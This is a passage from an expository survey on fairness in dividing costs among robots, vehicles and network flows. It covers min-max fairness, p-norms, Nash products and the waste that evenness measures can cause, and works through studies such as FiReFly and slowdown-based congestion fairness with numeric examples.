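The counterpart of max-min fairness for costs is min-max fairness. A feasible allocation x is min-max fair if no participant's cost can be lowered without raising the cost of another participant whose cost is already at least as high. Formally, for every feasible allocation y and participant s with yₛ < xₛ, there is a participant t with yₜ > xₜ ≥ xₛ.

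Plan Q meets this condition. Switching to P would save the first robot 4 km, but the second robot, which already drives farther, would go from 6 km to 8 km. Plan P does not meet it, because switching to Q would save the second robot 2 km, and only the first robot would drive farther, going from 1 km to 5 km.

Radunović and Le Boudec point out that negating every cost turns the min-max condition into the max-min one, so the earlier results on existence and uniqueness still apply. Leximin now compares the largest costs first.

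Water-filling carries over to costs less well because it relies on free disposal, the assumption that anyone can take a smaller share. The equivalent for costs is that anyone can take on more, which capacity limits often prevent. In Radunović and Le Boudec's example, two servers send parts of one data stream to the same client over the two-flow network from the first section. Server 1's link has capacity 7, server 2's has capacity 3, and the shared link has capacity 8. The client needs a total rate of at least 7, and the aim is to keep the load on each server low.

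Water-filling for costs would keep the two loads equal and lower them together. The client needs 7 in total, so equal loads would have to be at least 3.5 each, but server 2's link carries only 3. No feasible allocation has equal loads, so the method fails at its first step. Max-min Programming succeeds because it only requires each load to be at most T. Server 2 can supply at most 3, so server 1 must supply at least 4, which makes 4 the smallest possible T. Only the allocation (4, 3) meets the client's requirement at that T, so it is the min-max fair allocation. Water-filling would fail in the same way for a robot team if one robot's battery were too small for an equal share of the work.

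Minimising only the longest trip is a weaker rule than leximin, just as maximising only the smallest share was. Matl, Hartl and Vidal (2016) illustrate the difference with four drivers in their survey *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems*. One plan gives the drivers workloads of 20, 15, 10 and 5, and another gives them 20, 10, 10 and 10. The longest workload is 20 in both, so the simpler rule ranks the plans equally. Leximin selects the second plan because its second-longest workload is 10 rather than 15. But both rules rank 19, 19, 11 and 1 above 20, 10, 10 and 10, because its longest workload is one unit shorter, whatever the other workloads are.

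Shortening the longest trip can also add a lot of total distance. The survey cites a result by Bertazzi, Golden and Wang that, with k vehicles, the plan with the shortest longest trip can cover up to k times the distance of the plan with the least total distance. The limit is k because the first plan's total is at most k times its longest trip, and that trip is no longer than the longest trip in the second plan, which is no longer than the second plan's total.

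### From total cost to the longest trip

The alpha-fair family also has a version for costs. The planner minimises

c₁^p + c₂^p + … + cₙ^p, with p at least 1.

A planner can minimise the sum of the robots' distances, each raised to the power p. Apart from a constant factor, this is the alpha-fair formula with α = 1 − p, minimised instead of maximised. Routing researchers usually minimise the p-th root of the sum, called the p-norm, which leads to the same choice. When one robot has driven twice as far as another, an extra metre for the first counts 2^(p−1) times as much as one for the second. At p = 1 all metres count equally, and the rule minimises total distance. As p grows, the longest trip outweighs all the others, and the rule approaches minimising that trip's length.

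In the example, the rule selects P at p = 1, where the sums are 9 for P and 11 for Q. At p = 2 the sums are 1 + 64 = 65 for P and 25 + 36 = 61 for Q, so the rule selects Q. The switch happens at about p = 1.8.

The case p = 2 corresponds to α = −1, the value at which the alpha-fair formula matches Jain's index. Maximising the sum of squared shares favours an unequal division, but minimising the sum of squared costs favours an equal one. The sum of squared costs equals n × (mean² + variance), so minimising it penalises a long average trip as well as an uneven division.

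Bhadoriya, Deka and Sundar (2024), in *Equitable Routing*, study this family for vehicles that leave one depot and must together visit every target. They warn that raising p can either raise or lower fairness as measured by Jain's index or the Gini coefficient, which makes it hard to choose p. For example, the four drivers could have workloads of (20, 10, 10, 10) or (19, 19, 11, 1), which both total 50. At p = 2, the sums of squares are 700 and 844, so the first plan has the smaller sum and is chosen. From p = 14 onwards the second plan is chosen, because 20^p then exceeds 2 × 19^p. A designer who raises p from 2 to 14 to get a fairer plan therefore lowers Jain's index from 0.89 to 0.74.

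### Why proportional fairness doesn't carry over

Proportional fairness maximises the product of the shares, so the obvious counterpart for costs is to minimise their product. This rule selects the uneven plan P, whose product is 1 × 8 = 8, over Q, whose product is 5 × 6 = 30. A third plan in which one robot stayed parked and the other drove 20 km would rank above both, because its product is zero.

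The trouble is that proportional fairness compares percentage changes, and a given change is a larger percentage of a small number than of a large one. It therefore protects whoever has the smallest number, which is the worst-off participant when the numbers are shares but the best-off when they are costs. Switching from P to Q raises the first robot's distance by 400% and cuts the second's by only 25%, so by percentages the switch looks much worse than staying at P. Using the reciprocal 1/c as each robot's utility doesn't help, because the product of the reciprocals is largest when the product of the costs is smallest.

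A more promising approach is to subtract each robot's cost from a fixed value B, such as the value of the work it does, and treat the remainder as its utility. The planner then maximises the Nash product. For P this is (B − 1)(B − 8) = B² − 9B + 8, and for Q it is (B − 5)(B − 6) = B² − 11B + 30. Q has the larger product when B is below 11, and P when B is above 11. With B = 10, the products are 18 for P and 20 for Q. With B = 20, they are 228 and 210. (B must be above 8, or P leaves the second robot with no positive utility.)

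The designer's choice of B therefore determines which plan counts as fair. If B is only slightly larger than the longest trip in a plan, the robot making that trip has almost zero utility, and the product is tiny unless the planner shortens the trip. If B is very large, log(B − c) is close to log B − c/B, so maximising the sum of logarithms is nearly the same as minimising total distance. B plays the same role as p, but it looks like a fact about the task rather than a parameter the designer chooses.

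Work on where to place public facilities uses this conversion. In *Nash Welfare and Facility Location* (2023), people live along a street of length 1, and each person's utility is 1 minus their distance to the facility. *FLIGHT* (2025) uses the same utility and writes the objective as a sum of logarithms. Suppose two people live at position 0 and one at position 1. Maximising the Nash product puts the facility at ⅓. Changing only the utility, to 2 minus the distance, moves the facility to 0, which minimises total distance but gives the person at position 1 the longest possible walk.

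Nash had a principled choice of zero, which was the outcome without an agreement. Rival drone operators may have one too, since each could work out what its flights would cost if the talks failed. Robots that belong to one owner don't negotiate, so any zero has to come from something else, such as battery range. Robots that can drive 10 km on a charge would then follow plan Q. With 20 km batteries they would switch to plan P, although the trip lengths in each plan would not have changed.

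Another common utility is a^c, where c is the distance and a is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9. It shrinks by a fixed fraction with each kilometre and has a natural zero, which it approaches as the trip gets longer. But log(a^c) = c × log a, and a is the same for every robot, so the sum of the logarithms is log a times the total distance. Because log a is negative, maximising this sum means minimising total distance. In the example, the Nash product is 0.9⁹ = 0.39 for P and 0.9¹¹ = 0.31 for Q, so the proportionally fair rule selects P. The rule again depends on percentage changes in utility, and every extra kilometre reduces a robot's utility by 10%, whether it has driven 1 km or 8 km.

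*DISPATCH* (Liu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) multiplies this utility by how well a robot suits its task, so its sum of logarithms also depends on suitability and the weight of each task. When those are equal, the sum depends only on total distance. With a larger α, the alpha-fair rule again gives some weight to avoiding long trips. With a = 0.9, it still selects P at α = 2 but selects Q at α = 3.

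### How economists divide chores

Economists have studied the same problem with chores, which they call bads. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) compares how a price-based rule divides goods and bads. For goods, everyone gets the same budget, and the rule finds prices at which people's favourite affordable purchases use up exactly what is available. When utilities are additive, meaning that a bundle's value is the sum of its parts' values, the result is always the allocation with the largest Nash product. For bads, prices act as wages. Everyone must earn the same amount and chooses the least unpleasant way to do so.

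With bads, the resulting divisions are critical points of the product of the costs along the Pareto efficient allocations, meaning local maxima, local minima or other points where the product is momentarily level. There are often several such divisions. In one example, two people divide three chores, which they can split.

| Chore | Cost to person 1 | Cost to person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 |
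| b | 3 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 |

Person 1 does chore a in all four divisions that satisfy the price rule. If person 2 does b and c, the costs to persons 1 and 2 are (1, 2). If they split c equally, the costs are (1.5, 1.5). If person 1 does all of c, the costs are (2, 1). If person 1 also does a sixth of b, the costs are (2.5, 0.83). In all four divisions, neither person prefers the other's chores.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the Pareto efficient division with the largest product of costs, though they offer no specific fairness argument for it. Here, that division gives each person a cost of 1.5, for a product of 2.25. The restriction to Pareto efficient divisions is needed because otherwise the product could be increased by making everyone's work harder. Minimising the product would give all three chores to one person.

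One could instead divide relief from chores, which is a good. Each person's utility would be the cost saved compared with doing every chore alone, a cost of 5 for person 1 and 4 for person 2. The Nash product of these savings is largest at (2, 1), a different one of the four divisions, so the result again depends on where zero utility is set. With three people, each chore yields two exemptions to hand out, and nobody can use more than one. Bogomolnaia and colleagues attribute the differences between goods and bads to such limits.

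The number of possible divisions can grow exponentially with the number of people and chores, and an example with six people and five chores has 31. Having many solutions also makes the outcome unstable. With at least four people and two chores, no rule that always selects one division can be Pareto efficient, envy-free and continuous. Under a continuous rule, a small change in the stated costs causes only a small change in the outcome, which would matter to a robot team whose energy estimates shift slightly from day to day.

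A second impossibility result shows that reducing the work can leave someone worse off. Suppose chore a costs person 1 one unit and person 2 four units, while chore b costs person 1 four and person 2 one. The natural division gives each person their easier chore, at a cost of 1 each. Now eight ninths of chore a disappears. If the rule guarantees that nobody bears more than half of what all the chores would cost them, person 2 may bear at most (4/9 + 1)/2 = 0.72. Person 1 must therefore do at least 0.28 of chore b, at a cost of at least 1.11, which is more than before. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that no Pareto efficient rule for dividing bads can keep this guarantee and always avoid such outcomes. Under the price rule for goods, by contrast, extra goods never hurt anyone. *Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities* (2016), an earlier version of this research, described the contrast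 as unexpected.

Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, show that the problem extends beyond products. No rule that depends only on the list of participants' costs, such as the sum, the longest trip or the p-norm, can guarantee that each of n participants bears at most 1/n of what it would cost them to do everything. Nor can any such rule guarantee a limit of some fixed multiple of that share smaller than n, and a limit of n times the share is useless because it allows one participant to do all the work.

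The p-norm does better if the planner first divides each participant's cost by what it would cost that participant to do every chore. Minimising the p-norm of these fractions keeps each one to at most n^(1/p) times the 1/n standard. For ten participants, that factor is 3.2 at p = 2 and 1.26 at p = 10. This result assumes that chores can be split. For two participants and chores that can't be split, Eckart and colleagues prove that any p of at least 2 gives a Pareto efficient division in which setting aside a single chore removes any envy. For three or more participants, they show only that values of p below the number of participants can fail.

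### Equality bought by waste

Under another plan, R, both robots drive 8 km. This might be because the first robot takes a pointless detour, or because the planner gave each robot the deliveries farthest from it.

| Plan | Distances (km) | Total | Longest trip | Sum of squares | Standard deviation | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 8 | 9 | 8 | 65 | 3.5 | 0.62 |
| Q | 5, 6 | 11 | 6 | 61 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
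| R | 8, 8 | 16 | 8 | 128 | 0 | 1 |

Both robots drive farther under R than under Q, but a planner that minimised the standard deviation or maximised Jain's index would choose R because it is perfectly equal. Maximising Jain's index wasted link capacity in the two-flow network for the same reason. The fault is worse here because a detour uses up energy, time and tyres, while idle capacity only withholds a benefit from somebody.

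Matl and colleagues attribute the fault to a lack of monotonicity. A measure of inequality for costs is monotonic if raising somebody's cost never improves the score. The longest trip and leximin are monotonic, but the range (the longest trip minus the shortest), the mean absolute deviation, the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient are not. For example, workloads of 10, 9, 8 and 7 have a smaller range than workloads of 5, 4, 2 and 1, so they score better even though every workload is larger.

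Many researchers try to prevent waste by minimising total distance and inequality together and listing the plans with the best trade-offs. A plan stays on the list unless another plan is at least as good on both counts and better on one. This doesn't exclude R, because it has lower inequality than P or Q.

To find out how often this happens, Matl and colleagues enumerated every feasible plan for 60 small routing problems, each with 14 customers and two to five vehicles. With the longest trip or leximin as the measure, the average list had about four plans, and none was wasteful. With the four non-monotonic measures, the average list had 30 to 43 plans. Only 15–18% of those plans sent every vehicle along the shortest route through its own stops, and only 11–14% avoided the fault in R, meaning that no cheaper available plan made every trip as short or shorter.

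In one problem with five vehicles, the leximin plan gave them trips of 72 to 75 units, for a total of 370. The plan with the lowest mean absolute deviation gave them trips of 98.1 to 98.7 units, for a total of 492. It reduced the deviation from 1.16 units to 0.22, but every vehicle drove about a third farther.

Even when each vehicle had to take the shortest route through its stops, about 70% of the listed plans were still wasteful, because a planner can also lengthen trips by giving customers to the wrong vehicles. Most of the waste appeared in plans that cost more than the leximin plan. Matl and colleagues prove that all such plans are bad choices when there are two vehicles. The longest trip in a costlier plan is at least as long as the longest trip in the leximin plan. If the other trip is also at least as long as its counterpart, neither vehicle gains anything. If it is shorter, the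 plan is both costlier and less even.

Making the trips more equal also didn't require waste in these problems. In the plans with the shortest total distance, the longest trip was about twice as long as the shortest. Moving to the sound plan with the next-shortest total distance cut that gap by around 40% on average and raised total distance by only about 2%.

The same fault appears when the cost is time. The survey describes a study of deliveries with time windows in which optimising evenness added needless waiting to some tours. FairFly's simplest fairness function similarly lengthened flights, and learning agents can learn to loiter if their reward depends on evenness. In facility planning, directly optimising evenness can put facilities as far from everyone as possible, because access is then almost equal, though very poor.

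### When equal loads do mean an early finish

Evenness is a better target for servers than for vehicles. In the doctoral dissertation *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) studies load balancers, the machines in a data centre that pass incoming requests to servers. The aim is to minimise the makespan, which here is the time the busiest server needs to clear its queue. Each balancer observes only its own traffic, so it can't calculate the makespan directly. Ding therefore trains each one to minimise the variance of the servers' remaining times, and argues that the lowest variance also gives the shortest makespan.

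Minimising the variance of the loads also minimises the largest load if the total is fixed and the balancers can divide it equally. If N servers have C hours of work between them, the busiest can't have less than the average, C/N. Equal loads give it exactly C/N, so no other division finishes sooner. Ding infers the result from a proof that the variance is at most the square of the largest load minus C²/N². The two sides of that bound are equal only when all loads are equal.

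If exact equality is impossible, the conclusion can fail even with a fixed total. Workloads of (20, 10, 10, 10) hours have a variance of 18.75, and workloads of (19, 19, 11, 1) hours have a variance of 54.75. The first division is more even, but the second finishes an hour earlier.

The proof also treats the sum of the servers' times as fixed, which is exact only if the servers are equally fast, because moving a request to a slower server adds to the total time. The conclusion still holds if the balancers can split the work freely. Suppose there are 12 units of work, and one server handles 2 units per hour and the other 1. Giving them 8 and 4 units keeps both busy for 4 hours. Since neither server is idle during that time, no other split can finish sooner.

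Web traffic comes close to these conditions, since it consists of many small requests. In Ding's tests with two balancers and seven servers, Wikipedia pages loaded in 0.141 seconds on average when a standard learning method was trained on variance and in 0.217 seconds when it was trained on makespan. At a slightly higher traffic rate, the averages were 0.286 seconds for variance and 0.263 seconds for makespan. The results varied too much for these differences to favour either training target.

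Delivery robots rarely meet the conditions, because a team can't split a parcel and the total distance depends on who delivers what. The number of parcels is fixed, so a planner can't equalize parcel counts by adding unnecessary work, but it can equalize distances by giving some robots longer routes than they need. Matl, Hartl and Vidal (2018) report in *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing* that the trade-off between cost and balance depends mainly on which quantity the planner balances and less on which formula measures the imbalance.

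### Keeping waste out of a fair plan

The simplest remedy is to optimise only monotonic measures. Matl and colleagues recommend minimising the longest trip or using leximin whenever the total can vary. Leximin gave about 20% more trade-off plans in their experiments, but it is harder to implement and explain. The p-norm is also monotonic, since raising any cost raises the sum.

Monotonic measures exclude pure waste, but they can still accept a lot of extra distance for a small gain. If three robots can drive either 10 km each or 1, 1 and 10.1 km, minimising the longest trip selects the first plan, which adds 17.9 km to the total to save one robot 100 metres. The p-norm with p = 2 selects the second plan, because the sums of squared distances are 300 for the first and about 104 for the second.

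Another option is to add total cost to the objective, as the FiReFly planner does with energy. For example, a planner might minimise total distance plus w times the standard deviation. In the example, this selects P when w is below ⅔, Q when it is between ⅔ and 10, and R when it is above 10, so including total cost prevents waste only if it has enough weight. With two robots, lengthening the shorter trip by 1 km adds 1 to the total and lowers the standard deviation by 0.5, so needlessly lengthening a trip never improves the objective when w is at most 2. For n robots the limit is n/√(n − 1), or about 3.3 for ten. This resembles the limit that Lan and colleagues found for alpha-fairness.

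A planner can also discard dominated plans before it measures evenness. A plan is dominated if another makes no robot's cost higher and at least one robot's cost lower. Q dominates R, so only P and Q remain, and every variance-based score then selects Q. For two robots that can swap routes at no extra cost, the remaining plan with the smallest gap is always the leximin plan. This is not guaranteed for larger teams. Neither (20, 10, 10, 10) nor (19, 19, 11, 1) dominates the other, but the first has the lower variance and the second has the shorter longest trip. A planner can also discard a plan only if it knows of another that dominates it. Matl and colleagues could list every plan for 14 customers, but for larger problems they suggest checking whether moving or exchanging a few customers would improve a plan.

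Bhadoriya and colleagues treat evenness as a constraint instead. Their planner minimises total distance while keeping the tours' Gini coefficient, or a related measure, within a limit that the designer chooses. They scale the Gini coefficient so that 1 means one vehicle does all the driving, which makes it 0.78 for P, 0.09 for Q and 0 for R. A limit of 0.5 excludes P, and the planner selects Q because it is shorter than R. A limit of 0.05 also excludes Q, leaving only R. The designer should therefore tighten the limit a little at a time and watch the total distance, because a sudden rise may mean that the planner is making the tours more even by adding detours.

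Ye, Zhang and Dekker (2015), in *Fair task allocation in transportation*, avoid the problem by equalising the number of jobs each trucking company gets, because the total number of jobs is fixed. Trucks in the port of Rotterdam often stand idle between jobs, and the terminals could pay their owners to move containers in the meantime. Each job is therefore a benefit to the trucking company and a cost to the terminals. The method first assigns as many jobs as possible, then makes the number per company max-min fair, and finally picks the cheapest of the equally fair allocations.

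In a small example from Ye and colleagues, three companies bid for five jobs. The lowest possible cost is 95, and one way to reach it gives all five jobs to one company. Max-min fairness requires giving the companies one, one and three jobs, which costs at least 105. Fairness adds about 11% to the cost here, but it added very little in most of their larger tests. Ye and colleagues count jobs because companies are unlikely to reveal what each job is worth to them. A short move between neighbouring terminals therefore counts the same as a long one across the port, so a company could receive its fair number of jobs and still do most of the driving.

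## Which cost should be compared: distance, time, energy or delay?

Trucking companies with equal numbers of jobs can drive very different distances, and robots that drive equal distances can use very different amounts of time or energy. The table shows one trip by each of three ground robots and a drone. Delay is the extra time a trip takes because other robots are in the way.

| Robot | Distance (m) | Time (min) | Energy (kJ) | Delay (min) |
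|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drives without stopping | 600 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| B drives, then waits for a lift that others are using | 300 | 10 | 36 | 5 |
| C drives at half A's speed | 300 | 10 | 42 | 0 |
| D, a drone, flies and then hovers until a landing pad is free | 300 | 5 | 60 | 4 |

These figures assume that A and B draw 100 watts while driving and 20 while standing, that C draws 70 watts, and that the drone draws 200 watts whenever it is in the air.

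Each column ranks the robots differently. B has the longest delay but uses the least energy, because it draws little power while standing still. The drone has the shortest trip in minutes but ties with A for the highest energy use, because hovering takes about as much power as flying. C takes as long as A to cover half of A's distance, but only because it is slow, not because another robot delayed it.

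The reason for wanting fairness usually determines which cost to compare. Distance matters for tyre wear, energy for battery life, and time for finishing early. Rival operators have most reason to care about delay, because it is the part of the cost they impose on one another.

Research on path finding often hides these differences by placing the robots on a grid, where each one either moves a square or waits at every time step. *Anytime Multi-Agent Path Finding with an Adaptive Delay-Based Heuristic* (2024) defines delay as the length of a robot's path minus the length of the shortest path to its goal. A wait counts as a step, so distance and time become the same number, and energy is not counted. A plan that is fair by this measure may still drain the robots' batteries unevenly.

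### Balancing one quantity rarely balances another

Matl and colleagues (2018) measured how much the choice of quantity matters for delivery vehicles. They looked at the distance each vehicle drives, the load it carries and the number of stops it makes. Companies use all three. For example, parcel firms tend to count stops, and grocery distributors look at load. The study combined each quantity with six measures of balance, including the largest value, leximin, the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient, which made 18 criteria.

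They solved 40 small problems exactly, each with 20 customers and five vehicles, and 70 larger ones approximately, with up to 200 customers and 50 vehicles. For each criterion, they listed the plans with the best trade-offs between total distance and balance, then scored each list by the other 17 criteria. A score of 100% means the list is as good as one made for the criterion used to score it. The table gives average scores on the larger problems, with the standard deviation as the measure throughout.

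| Plans made to balance | Judged on distance | Judged on load | Judged on stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 100% | 55% | 49% |
| Load | 34% | 100% | 49% |
| Stops | 29% | 50% | 100% |

Changing the fairness measure while keeping the same quantity lowered scores much less, except when the quantity was distance. Plans that balanced load by the standard deviation scored 99.5% when judged by the Gini coefficient and 89% by leximin. For distance, plans made for leximin scored only 68% when judged by the standard deviation, and plans made for the standard deviation scored 72% by leximin.

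Total distance, time, energy and delay can all vary from plan to plan, so a planner that evens out any of these costs needs some protection against the waste described in the previous section.

On the larger problems, plans with nearly the best possible balance in any one quantity were at most 5% or 10% longer in total than the shortest plan. An operator can usually balance the quantity it cares about without making the plan much longer, but it has to pick the right one, because balancing one quantity doesn't balance the others. The vehicles in these problems never get in one another's way, so the study has no results on delay.

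### Raw cost or cost relative to the solo trip

After picking a quantity, the designer must still decide how to compare robots with different errands. Suppose robot A's errand would take 2 minutes with no other robots in the building, and robot B's would take 10. They meet at a narrow corridor, and one must wait 2 minutes for the other.

| Plan | Times of A and B (min) | Delays (min) | Times divided by solo times |
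|---|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4 and 10 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| B waits | 2 and 12 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1.2 |

Min-max fairness applied to raw times selects the plan in which A waits, because the longest trip is then 10 minutes instead of 12. It selects the plan in which B waits when applied to the ratios, because the largest ratio is then 1.2 instead of 2. The two plans tie on the delays.

Comparing raw times consistently makes the robot with the short errand give way, as long as it still finishes first. Comparing ratios favours that robot, because any given wait is a larger fraction of its errand. Making raw times fully equal would require A to take 10 minutes over a 2-minute errand, and making raw distances equal would require it to detour until it had travelled as far as B. If the robots could split the wait, equal delays would give each 1 minute, while equal ratios would give A 20 seconds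 and B 100 seconds, making both trips about 17% longer than they would be alone.

*Counterfactual Fairness Filter for Fair-Delay Multi-Robot Navigation* (Asano, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) defines each robot's delay as its travel time minus the time it would have needed with no other robots to avoid, and treats a plan as fairer when the variance of the delays is smaller. The aim is to avoid cases where one robot arrives an hour late and the others only ten minutes late. Comparing differences suits a service where someone is waiting for each robot, because a customer whose lunch is ten minutes late loses the same ten minutes whether the kitchen is near or far. Ratios fit better where people expect a longer trip to vary more, or where an operator's costs grow with the length of its missions.

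Planners usually already have the solo cost. For example, the search in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* first finds the fewest steps each agent would need to reach its goal alone, then lengthens the paths as needed to avoid collisions.

Dividing by the solo cost has two weaknesses, however. A parked robot that has to move aside for another has a solo cost of zero, so even a one-metre move gives it an infinite ratio. More seriously, the ratio measures interference and ignores workload. In the first section's example with two parcels, one robot can deliver both and drive 8 km while the other stays parked. Nothing gets in the first robot's way, so its ratio is 1, the best possible. Solo costs are therefore useful when each robot arrives with its own mission, as in shared airspace, but nearly useless when the planner assigns the tasks.

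### Flight time in FairFly

Kurtz and Abbas compare flight times, but they refer each one to a range instead of a solo time. If a drone's mission could take anywhere from ℓ_min to ℓ_max time steps, a flight of ℓ steps has the score

α = (ℓ − ℓ_min)/(ℓ_max − ℓ_min).

A flight of 6 steps in a range from 2 to 10 has a score of α = ½. Both fairness functions from the first section, variance alone and variance with a penalty on long flights, use these scores. A third function lets operators pay for a heavier penalty on their own flights. Kurtz and Abbas ran all three on five drones with deadlines of 10, 8, 5, 6 and 7 steps.

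| Fairness function | Flight times | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Variance only | 10, 8, 5, 6, 7 | 36 |
| Variance and penalty | 9, 7, 5, 6, 6 | 33 |
| Variance and penalty, with priority for the first two drones | 7, 6, 5, 6, 7 | 31 |

Using variance alone again kept every drone in the air until its deadline. The last two rows are more surprising. When the first two operators had priority, the total was lower and the longest flight fell from 9 steps to 7, while only the fifth drone did worse, by one step. This is probably because the priority weights also strengthened the overall penalty on long flights, which suggests that the penalty in the second row was too weak.

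Using the deadline as one end of the range also gives operators an incentive to claim earlier deadlines than they have, because at the same α, a drone with an earlier deadline gets a shorter flight. A solo time is harder to manipulate because it depends on where the drone starts and where it is going.

### Energy in FiReFly

FiReFly, the successor by Fronda and colleagues, changes both the quantity and the reference. It divides each drone's energy by its solo cost, which gives a normalised energy. A value of 1.3 means that the presence of others raised the drone's energy use by 30%. Fronda and colleagues define four functions, each of which the planner tries to make as small as possible:

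1. the variance of the drones' normalised energies
2. the same variance plus a small multiple of the energy that the whole team uses
3. the variance of the drones' surges, meaning jumps in energy use from one time step to the next beyond a set threshold
4. the surge variance plus the same energy term

The energy term is there because minimizing variance alone would unfairly keep a drone at the others' energy level even when it could use less without raising theirs. Surges matter because they strain the aircraft and jolt its payload.

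The planner measures energy as the sum of the squared accelerations in the drone's flight. This makes the calculation easy, but a drone that hovers steadily doesn't accelerate, so its hovering counts as using no energy. For a given flight distance, the smallest possible sum falls with the cube of the flight time. Doubling the time cuts the measured energy to an eighth, although a real drone would have to hold itself up for twice as long. One stated aim is to stop some drones from wasting energy while they loiter, but this measure leaves out most of that waste.

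At each time step, FiReFly first plans a fair trajectory for every drone from the current moment to its deadline, counting the energy already spent but ignoring collisions. Each drone solves its own part of the problem while treating the others' latest plans as fixed, then the drones exchange results and repeat this until the plans stop changing. A safety filter then changes the next command as little as possible to keep the drones clear of obstacles and each other. Planning and safety are separate because solving for fairness and safety together would have been too slow. The filter has a central version, which computes all the commands at once, and a distributed version, in which each drone computes its own.

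In the first set of simulations, five drones flew to one goal area past one to five obstacles, in 200 random layouts. The baseline was the central safety filter with no fairness planner. With the planner and the distributed filter, every drone reached the goal in time in every trial, and the result was always fairer than the baseline, whichever fairness function the planner used. With the planner and the central filter, more drones arrived than in the baseline, but the success rate dropped as obstacles were added, and fairness improved in only a small fraction of trials.

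That last result is a problem for the paper's main claim. The central version differs from the baseline only in having the fairness planner, so it is the cleanest test of the planner, and the planner seldom helped there. The distributed version also has a different filter, which may account for some or most of its gain. A baseline with the distributed filter and no fairness planner would have shown how much. Fronda and colleagues also report how often fairness improved but not by how much.

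The second set used the distributed version with teams of 7 to 50 drones around one obstacle, in 20 random layouts per team size. Nearly all the drones reached their goals. Fairness improved more often as teams grew to 15 drones, then less often at 20 and 50, because the filter has to override the fair trajectories more often in dense traffic. The table gives the average time in seconds to compute one step.

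| Drones | FairFly | FiReFly planner | FiReFly safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35.7 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| 15 | 109.7 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 20 | over 300 | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| 50 | over 300 | 0.014 | 0.053 |

FiReFly can keep up with time steps of 0.2 seconds even with 50 drones, but its results are less fair at that size. Letting the drones exchange plans until they agreed more closely improved fairness in nearly 70% of the 50-drone trials, but it took about a thousand times as long, which is too slow to use during flight. Planning once before take-off and then running only the safety filter saved time but made the results less fair. Fronda and colleagues suggest replanning carefully every few steps as a compromise, but they have not yet tested this.

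### The same dispute in networking

Network engineers have debated which quantity to compare for longer than roboticists have. Briscoe (2007), in *Flow Rate Fairness*, argued against comparing flow rates at all. He held that a rate is a poor measure of benefit, because a bit of a text message can be worth far more to its user than a bit of video, and a poor measure of cost, because sending more data imposes no cost on other users when the network is idle. He proposed that fairness should apply to the cost each user imposes on others, measured as congestion volume, which is roughly the amount of a user's data that the network has to drop. If two users send at 200 and 300 kb/s into a 450 kb/s line for half a second, the line drops 10% of the data, and the users' congestion volumes are 10 and 15 kilobits.

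For robots, the equivalent is the delay a robot causes rather than the delay it suffers. Suppose a slow robot leads two faster ones down a narrow aisle and holds each of them up for 3 minutes. The delays suffered are 0, 3 and 3 minutes, so the slow robot appears best off, but the delays caused are 6, 0 and 0. Equalising the delays suffered would make the slow robot wait somewhere without helping any robot. The delays caused are a reason to let the faster robots go ahead.

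Zapletal and Kuipers (2023), in *Slowdown as a Metric for Congestion Control Fairness*, also reject equal rates, but they keep the focus on the delay a user suffers. A flow's slowdown is the time it takes to finish divided by the time it would ideally take alone. This is FiReFly's ratio with time in place of energy. It carries the same information as the harm that Ware and colleagues calculate for completion times, since harm equals 1 − 1/slowdown. Adding 2 seconds to a half-second download gives a slowdown of 5, which annoys people, while the same delay on a one-minute download gives 1.03, which they hardly notice.

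Zapletal and Kuipers's main example has two equal downloads that would each take 30 seconds alone. If they share the link equally, both finish after 60 seconds. If the first gets 75% of the link, it finishes after 40 seconds, and the second then has the whole link and still finishes after 60. Zapletal and Kuipers call a situation fair when no flow prolongs another unnecessarily. Under that definition the slowdowns of 1.33 and 2 are fair, and raising the first slowdown to 2 would delay the first download without helping the second.

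Zapletal and Kuipers, who propose judging fairness by slowdown instead of equal rates, tested the idea on six servers with a 100 Mb/s bottleneck. When one long download shared a plain first-come queue with short ones, a short flow's slowdown reached 93 in the worst case. Fair queuing, which gives flows equal rates, reduced the maximum to between about 3 and 5.5, close to what the flows experienced alone. They had expected a scheduler that favoured short flows to do better still, but it didn't, because short flows spend most of their time getting up to speed. Equal rates therefore worked decently in practice even when judged by slowdown.

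Equal rates also remain a design goal. Seshan, Arun and Agarwal (2026) present a congestion control algorithm with a proof of fairness, and say that every earlier algorithm can starve some flows in noisy conditions. A starved flow has a very high slowdown, so starvation is a failure whether fairness is judged by rate or by slowdown.

Slowdown applies only to tasks that can be completed. A robot can complete an errand, but a patrol, like a video call, has no point of completion, so for such tasks a designer has to go back to comparing rates of some kind.

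### One trip, one day or a running total

Every cost also has to be added up over some period. Briscoe gives the example of a refugee camp where a loaf arrives from time to time and the people in the queue divide it equally. If one person joins every queue and the others are different each time, equal slices are no longer fair because that person gets more bread in total, even though each division looks fair by itself.

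Measuring fairness over a longer period can also reduce the distance robots must drive to achieve it. In the previous section's example, two robots drove 1 and 8 km under plan P, and 5 and 6 km under plan Q. Over a single day, Q is the fair plan. But if the robots swap routes on the second day, each drives 9 km in total under P and 11 km under Q, so P is better for both.

*Workload Equity in Multi-Period Vehicle Routing Problems* (Nekooghadirli, Gendreau and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that first finds the shortest set of routes for each day, ignoring balance, and then assigns those routes to drivers so that the largest total distance any driver covers over the whole period is as small as possible. Over periods of five days or more, this balanced the drivers' totals almost perfectly without lengthening any day's routes. The method assumes that any driver can take any route, so it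 would not work for a team that mixes drones and ground robots.

The right period for comparing costs depends on how long the harm lasts. For wear it may be a month, and for battery use it is the time until the next charge. *Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform* (2024) adds up drivers' earnings over a week, on the grounds that drivers care more about weekly income than daily income. Delays to customers may need judging trip by trip, because the customers are usually different people each day.

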